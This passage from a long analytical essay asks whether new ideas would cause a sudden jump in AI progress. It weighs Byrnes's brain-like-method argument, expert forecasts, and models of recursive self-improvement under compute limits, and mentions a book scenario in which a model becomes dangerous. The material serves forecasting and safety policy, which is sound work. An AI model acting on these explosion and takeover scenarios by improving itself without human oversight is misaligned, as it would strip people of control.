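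OpenAI later used the same method to teach language models to follow instructions. In 2022 its testers preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For following instructions, the method helped more than a hundredfold increase in size. It made the model's existing abilities much easier to use but added little knowledge.

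Both ideas reached a mass audience with ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly five and a half years after the papers. Reasoning models spread much faster. OpenAI released o1-preview about two and a half years after the 2022 work on training models on their own correct solutions, and rivals released similar models within a few months, although OpenAI had not published its method. This counts against the scenario in which one project pulls far ahead by keeping an idea secret. A future idea might also have its full effect sooner than the transformer did, because the computers, the customers and the rest of the software already exist.

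A laboratory can copy an idea without getting its full benefit, though. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that Epoch's index shows a clear speedup in 2024 only for progress in OpenAI's models, and suggests that the acceleration METR found in Anthropic's models from late 2025 was the same change a year later. The data are sparse, and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI. If nostalgebraist is right, a leading laboratory took about a year to make full use of a widely known idea.

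### The bitter lesson

In March 2019, seven months before Russell's book came out, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten all others by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but the programs stopped improving, and simpler methods with more computing power overtook them. Deep search won in chess, and search combined with learning from self-play won in Go. The same thing happened in speech and image recognition.

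Language models seem to strongly support Sutton's view. Researchers spent decades on grammars and hand-coded facts, and a network trained to predict text outperformed all of those approaches. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the varied methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence produced by one much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Sutton is less sure, because language models also depend on enormous amounts of human knowledge in the form of text. In a 2025 interview, he said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

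The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days of the essay that the successful methods contained plenty of human design. For example, people gave image-recognition networks a structure that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Gundlach and colleagues' results support Brooks. If developers had only scaled up LSTMs, they would have needed hundreds of times as much compute by 2023.

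The two positions are closer than they look, because Sutton was recommending ideas that become more valuable as computing power grows. The transformer is an excellent example of one.

Finding ideas also takes computing power. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the machines that run experiments. Under this formula, the same researchers with ten times the machines would make progress 2.8 times as fast. Some of what the estimates credit to better methods is therefore an indirect result of scale, and the 56 percent can't be read as the share that researchers would have produced without more computing power.

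Russell's imaginary team of experts is a harder test of Necessity, because it had unlimited resources but only the ideas of 2019. The team could use both of the June 2017 papers. The 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 is about 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency rose at that rate from 2019 to 2023 and sixfold a year for the next three years, the team would need about 8,000 times as much compute to match a model of 2026. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is nearly 10³⁰, far more than anyone could buy. The later ideas were therefore necessary in practice. It is much less clear that they were necessary in principle, since a team with unlimited resources could also have tried reinforcement learning on its language models and might well have found the later methods by experiment.

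The new ideas also differed from those Russell expected. He was looking for an account of how a machine could build concepts, organise its actions and decide what to think about. Developers instead found ways to train networks so that these abilities emerged to some degree, often without being able to explain how. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this partly to the field's habit of using the same scores to measure systems and to improve them, which allows performance to rise without a mature theory. Researchers could make progress on Russell's problems without first understanding how such abilities work, and much more of that progress came from scale and experiment than he had thought possible.

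## Who still expects a breakthrough to cause a jump

A researcher can think that AI lacks an important idea without expecting a jump when someone finds it. Most of the well-known people who called for new ideas in 2025 and 2026 took that position, or at least said nothing about a jump. Others think people have no more big ideas to find but still expect very abrupt progress, because they expect AI to do the remaining research.

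The most committed believer in a jump is Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guessed that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models on a smooth path to superintelligence, a view he doesn't share. Others want new ideas but don't claim there will be a jump, including Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now heads Safe Superintelligence; and Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects a smooth curve. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, describes a very steep one.

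| | Abrupt arrival expected or possible | Gradual progress, or no jump claimed |
|---|---|---|
| People still have to find new ideas | Byrnes (June 2025); Bostrom (2025), as a possibility | LeCun (2024); Sutskever (November 2025); Russell (early 2026); Hassabis (April 2026) |
| People need no further breakthrough | *AI 2027* (April 2025), through AI that does AI research | Altman (January and June 2025) |

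All these statements predate the wave of mathematical results in the second half of 2026. Hassabis has given a newer forecast since.

### One insight in one laboratory

In 2025 Bostrom still thought, as he had in 2014, that "some key insight" in a laboratory could be enough, but he considered a longer wait more likely. The possibility of such an insight is easy to defend, since nobody can show that none exists. AI companies also have most of what they would need to put one into effect quickly.

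The main reason to doubt that a breakthrough would cause a jump is that the big ideas since 2017 brought only small gains at first. The transformer improved performance about as much as three years of growth in compute, and the first reasoning models added about as much as nine months of ordinary progress. The insight Bostrom imagined would have to bring a far larger gain than either. But two ideas are a tiny sample, and neither arrived when everything else was close to human level, as he imagined.

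Yudkowsky and Soares are hard to place in the table because their 2025 book leaves open whether language models will be enough. In its central story, a company gives a language model lasting memory, a way to reason without human language, and the ability to think better when it runs on more machines. The model becomes dangerous during one short run on famous mathematical problems. In 2026 language models solved many such problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, without becoming superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that these models lacked the lasting memory in their story. But agents already keep written notes and assign work to copies of themselves, so at least two of the three improvements first arrived in weaker forms.

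### Byrnes's argument for a brain-like method

Byrnes makes a much more specific prediction. He expects someone to discover a method of learning that resembles the brain's, and thinks it will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, perhaps far less. His argument has four premises:

1. Language models will never reach human level.
2. Intelligence has a fairly simple core, which people have and language models lack.
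3. A machine with that core will need very little compute.
4. Nearly all the research comes before the new method does anything impressive.

#### Language models will never get there

Byrnes counts an AI as human-level if it could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He compared the AI of 2025 to people who could run a company only if angels kept stepping in to assign them tasks. He didn't argue for this premise in the essay, and wrote that everyone would find out quite soon whether it was right.

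The evidence since then has mostly gone against Byrnes. He expected language models to remain research tools, like Google or a programming library, and never to become autonomous researchers. He also used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a problem can stay unsolved for a long time despite a large prize, and suggested that such a problem might have an elegant solution that is hard to find. Seventeen months later, a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, in a proof that takes millions of lines to write out for a computer. No AI has built a billion-dollar company by itself, so his premise could still be true, and he defended his argument again in a note he added in July 2026. But he now has to explain why a method that can do original mathematics will never be able to run a business.

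#### The simple core

His evidence for the second premise is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain must fit in the small human genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which helped their ancestors survive on the African savannah. A person can also learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours without any change to the brain's design.

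Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes argues that if any of these theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that does what the cortex does, and nobody has. He concludes that a very powerful learning algorithm exists and people don't know how it works.

In the comments on *Foom and Doom 1*, the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay, one reader pointed out that a simple core can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain most of how modern language models work, but researchers took many years to work out what it would say. The commenter also thought the brain was much more complicated than a language model.

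Another commenter argued that evolution keeps small changes that are useful straight away, so the brain must contain many innovations that each helped on their own, and a half-finished copy should therefore be useful too. A third commenter answered with the example of the steam engine, which engineers developed step by step from cruder machines that all worked. Someone who takes a modern engine apart and copies it piece by piece may still have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

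The steam engine example is a good defence of Bostrom's premise that the missing part has no useful partial version, but only if researchers copy the brain. If they build up from simpler learning programs, they will be in the same position as evolution and the early engineers, and will probably get a series of working machines.

#### Very little compute

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could run a human-level AI, and even train one from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. PaLM, one of Google's largest models that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹, which is 40,000 times less than the 10²⁶ operations that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. A chip that does 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about ten months, and twenty of them would finish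 in two weeks. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that.

The first commenter replied that the first version of a new method is usually wasteful. To match the best experts, it might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Companies have data centres large enough to train such a system, so they would build it long before anyone could train one on a gaming chip. The commenter expected this early system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before the gaming-chip version appeared.

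If efficiency then improved sixfold a year, as it has for language models, closing a thousandfold gap would take nearly four years. Byrnes would reject that rate. In his July 2026 note, he argued that steady gains in efficiency come from language models' reliance on data and compute, so they are weak evidence about a brain-like method. He also thinks that once researchers understand the brain in outline, they could draw on about 100,000 neuroscience papers for the details, which would be an overhang of techniques in Bostrom's sense.

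#### The short distance from unimpressive to superintelligent

The fourth premise matters most to the expectation of a jump. Byrnes estimates that turning a seemingly irrelevant method into superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. A team of fifteen could complete even the upper figure in two years. By his account, *AI 2027* puts the research needed at millions of person-years.

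He reasons that the new method won't learn mainly by imitation. A language model gains useful abilities quickly by copying what people have written, but he expects it to struggle to go far beyond that. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go without studying human games. He thinks any obstacle that could keep such a system from reaching superintelligence would have stopped it earlier, before it could use language or do serious intellectual work. Once it can do those things, its developers can make it larger and faster and run many copies.

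Go provides some support. According to the first commenter, between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to above the level of the best. But the commenter estimated that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. Go programs as a whole also spent many years in the human range, relying on human games and rules of thumb. Developers could likewise add imitation to a brain-like method and get something useful sooner.

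Byrnes doubted that this would work. For example, when Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she normally asks what he means. If a new part of her brain made her repeat his words in similar situations, she would probably learn less. Byrnes suggested that language models are like the older Go programs and the new method is like AlphaGo, which overtook those programs. The commenter pointed out that this comparison implies language models will do a large share of human work before the new method arrives, but Byrnes's essay describes a superintelligence appearing in a world much like that of 2025.

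Progress since then makes this reply stronger. Byrnes thinks a new method will attract little attention until it can do things language models can't. As language models improve, the new method has to be better before anyone notices it, which makes its arrival look more sudden. But its lead over the best existing AI will also be smaller. A new system at 100 on some scale would be 70 points ahead of language models at 30, but only 20 ahead if they had reached 80 by then.

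If all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't depend on self-improvement, because recalcitrance would be low from the moment the method started to work. A single training run might even take the system past human level to superintelligence in the same week. Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky, who put more weight on AI's ability to improve itself. Byrnes thinks that an AI good enough to do that will already be good at everything else, so the critical step will already have happened.

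He admits that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that someone could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The commenter forecast a takeoff of six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade, and did not assume that language models would reach human-level AI.

### Researchers who expect more ideas but claim no jump

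Russell still thought in early 2026 that human-level AI was several major breakthroughs away. TechSpot's 2025 news report *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* quotes him as saying that the huge investments in scaling "always seemed to me to be misplaced" because no comparable effort went into understanding what was going on. His position had changed little since *Human Compatible*, though much of what he listed there as still needed had been partly achieved.

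In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said he thought language models generalised far worse than people, and that fixing this needed new research more than extra scale. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and does almost as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever said that language models were like the first, only more so. He expected an AI that learns as well as a person in five to 20 years.

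Such a system could have large effects without another new idea. Sutskever pictured something like a very bright teenager who knows little but learns any job quickly. If a company put copies to work in thousands of different jobs and combined what they learned, the result would know more than any person could. The copies would need time on the job to learn this, whereas Byrnes pictured a single training run.

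LeCun has been the most explicit that there will be no jump. He thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI and that machines need to learn how the physical world works, largely from video. Yet in a March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he said he expected gradual progress as researchers solved one problem after another. He rejected the idea that someone would discover the secret to human-level AI and switch on a machine that had it.

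Hassabis has changed his forecast the most. Around the start of 2026, he thought one or two more big breakthroughs were probably necessary, and continual learning was one of his candidates. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that in April he named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved, and complained that a model could solve a hard mathematics problem and then fail at elementary logic. In June, according to AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！* (2026), he doubted that models improving themselves only through text and code would reach human level, because he thinks intelligence requires understanding the physical world.

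Hassabis nevertheless kept bringing the date forward. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May he was saying 2030 or perhaps earlier, and in October he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it was two to three years away. 24matins attributes part of his confidence to the progress of agents. His definition of AGI is demanding. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he means human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test". In the version he has described elsewhere, a model that knows only what physicists knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

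If Hassabis still thinks that an idea or two is missing, he must expect researchers to find and apply them within about three years. That is quick, but he hasn't said that any of them would cause a jump.

#### The AAAI survey

The best-known evidence that researchers doubt present methods is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025 with a long report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and collected the views of 475 others, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Of those surveyed, 76 percent said that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

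About 67 percent of the respondents were academics and 19 percent worked for companies, so only about 90 people came from industry, which trains the largest models. According to The Decoder, 53 percent were from North America. The panel gathered the answers as community feedback, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

The wording is a bigger problem, because "current approaches" is ambiguous. TechSpot described the question as one about adding computing power and data to current models. A respondent who read it that way might have answered "very unlikely" and still expected the reasoning models then coming out to provide what was missing. Another might have counted those models as a current approach. The survey is therefore good evidence that many academics in early 2025 believed in Necessity, but weak evidence of what they would say about the methods of December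 2026.

#### Why a new method might continue the old trend

Scott Alexander gives the clearest argument that new ideas could be necessary without causing a jump. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he responds to people who say human-level AI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that if something has lasted *a* years, it will probably last about as long again. In one common version, the chance that the wait will end within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*).

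The transformer was nine years old, so the formula gives a 50 percent chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. It gives a 25 percent chance within about five years for an idea as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010. The law gives only a rough guess from one number, but it shows that someone who believes in Necessity may still have to take an early date seriously.

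Alexander argues that a new method would most likely start at the level language models had reached and improve at the same rate. He says companies have little reason to gamble on another method while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already had, pick one that worked, and carry on.

Another of his points suggests a larger step, however. He notes that getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years mainly because companies had to scale up, which they have now done. A method discovered in 2030 could therefore get enormous amounts of compute at once. If it used that compute much better than language models do, its first large version would land well above the old trend, as the transformer would have if nobody had thought of it until 2026. Alexander's smooth continuation seems to require that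 companies first try the new method at moderate scale, or that it starts out worse than a mature language model.

### Present methods and a smooth curve

Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it, but he has also said that progress will be gradual. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back, but is "one smooth curve".

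The record since then is good evidence for this view. Time horizons and combined test scores kept rising without a large jump, and models gained abilities that critics had said would need a different kind of machine. Someone who extended the trends in 2025 would have made better forecasts than most experts did.

The critics can reply that "present methods" keep changing. OpenAI expressed its confidence four months after releasing its first reasoning model, which used a method its 2023 systems lacked. If every new technique counts as a present method once it works, the claim that present methods are enough can never be wrong. The claim is testable only with a fixed list of present methods, which should obviously exclude lasting learning after release. Altman also has a commercial interest in saying his company knows what to do.

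Progress can be smooth and still become extremely fast, as Altman recognised in the same essay. He described AI's help with AI research as an early form of self-improvement and wrote that progress would be very different if researchers could do ten years' work in one year, or in one month.

### AI that finds the ideas itself

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses *recursive self-improvement* to mean that an AI system can design and develop its own successor without people. The company says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are so uncertain about alignment.

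Well before that point, AI could take away the extra time that Russell thought the need for several ideas would provide. In the earlier example of four missing ideas, the chance of finding them all within a year was only 0.01 percent. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the chance rises to about 18 percent in one year and 60 percent in two. Even if each idea brought only a modest improvement, finding them all so quickly would look like a leap from outside.

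#### What Anthropic measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research was being done by AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its next version. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July records and sorted them into a tree with 378 detailed categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a six-level scale from no AI to full autonomy.

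Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, and did none of it with full autonomy. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work. The ratings may have been too generous because Claude models made them. The steep rise may also partly reflect the threshold for "leading" a task, since a modest improvement could have moved many tasks past it at once.

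If the 26 percent of tasks that Claude leads took no human time and the rest took as long as before, researchers would work only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If Claude led 90 percent, they would work ten times as fast, and at 99 percent, a hundred times. Most of the speedup would come at the end, when people are no longer needed for the last few kinds of task. A steady rise in automation could therefore cause a sudden rise in the speed of research.

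The last tasks may be the hardest to automate. Someone has to judge which experiments are worth running, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were weakest at judgment.

#### How progress could feed on itself

Published models of an intelligence explosion include a feedback loop in which better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, who then improve the software faster. The outcome depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

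Suppose AI does all the research, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes five months, close to the recent pace. Each doubling doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run. If each doubling needs 1.6 times as much work as the one before, it takes 80 percent as long (1.6/2). The first four doublings then take 5, 4, 3.2 and 2.6 months, and ten take about 22 months, compared with 50 at a constant pace. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much work, the first three take 5, 6.3 and 7.8 months, and progress slows.

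*AI 2027* describes the fast case. Byrnes uses Bostrom's equation to explain how his own view differs. Forecasters who focus on language models think recalcitrance is high and rising, but research effort will rise even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once someone has the right method.

#### Limited computers for experiments

The main objection is that researchers need computers as well as ideas. If a company had a hundred times as many AI researchers but the same data centres, most of the new researchers would be waiting to run their experiments.

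Under Tadepalli's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, doubling the number of researchers while compute stays fixed makes progress only 1.46 times as fast. In the fast case above, where each doubling needs 1.6 times as much work as the one before, each would then take 1.6/1.46, or about 1.1, times as long. The doublings would take 5, 5.5 and 6 months, and the explosion would fizzle out.

More efficient software can reduce the computing power that experiments need, which partly offsets the limit. But this helps less if a new method shows its value only in very large training runs. Davidson concludes that such methods make an explosion driven by software alone less likely, but probably not by much, and asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

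Estimates of the limit differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It also cites a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which implies they would have to work about eight times as fast. Anthropic had observed a speedup of about four times and put the required figure roughly ten times higher, at around 40. If Anthropic is right, AI will have to become far more useful before it changes the pace of progress much.

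The pace already seems to have changed, since METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. Globaia reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and that METR guessed, with uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup by October. The gain came mainly from AI helping human researchers, since AI could not yet make very important contributions on its own to the central parts of training. Faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

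Twice the earlier pace is still far from a jump. To fit ten years of progress into one, research would have to go ten times as fast. By Tadepalli's formula, that would take about 66 times as much labour with the same computers. A company that could run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers might well have that much labour, so limited compute would slow an explosion without ruling it out. But the formula may not hold so far beyond the data. If researchers and computers are poor substitutes for each other, extra labour will stop helping long before that point.

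Larsen and Dean (2026) base a policy proposal on the limit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they propose that AI companies use no more than 15 percent of their compute for research on making models more capable, and roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company without the cap uses 64 percent. By Tadepalli's formula, cutting this to 15 percent would slow software progress to about half its previous rate, which would delay the explosion by a year if it were otherwise about a year away.
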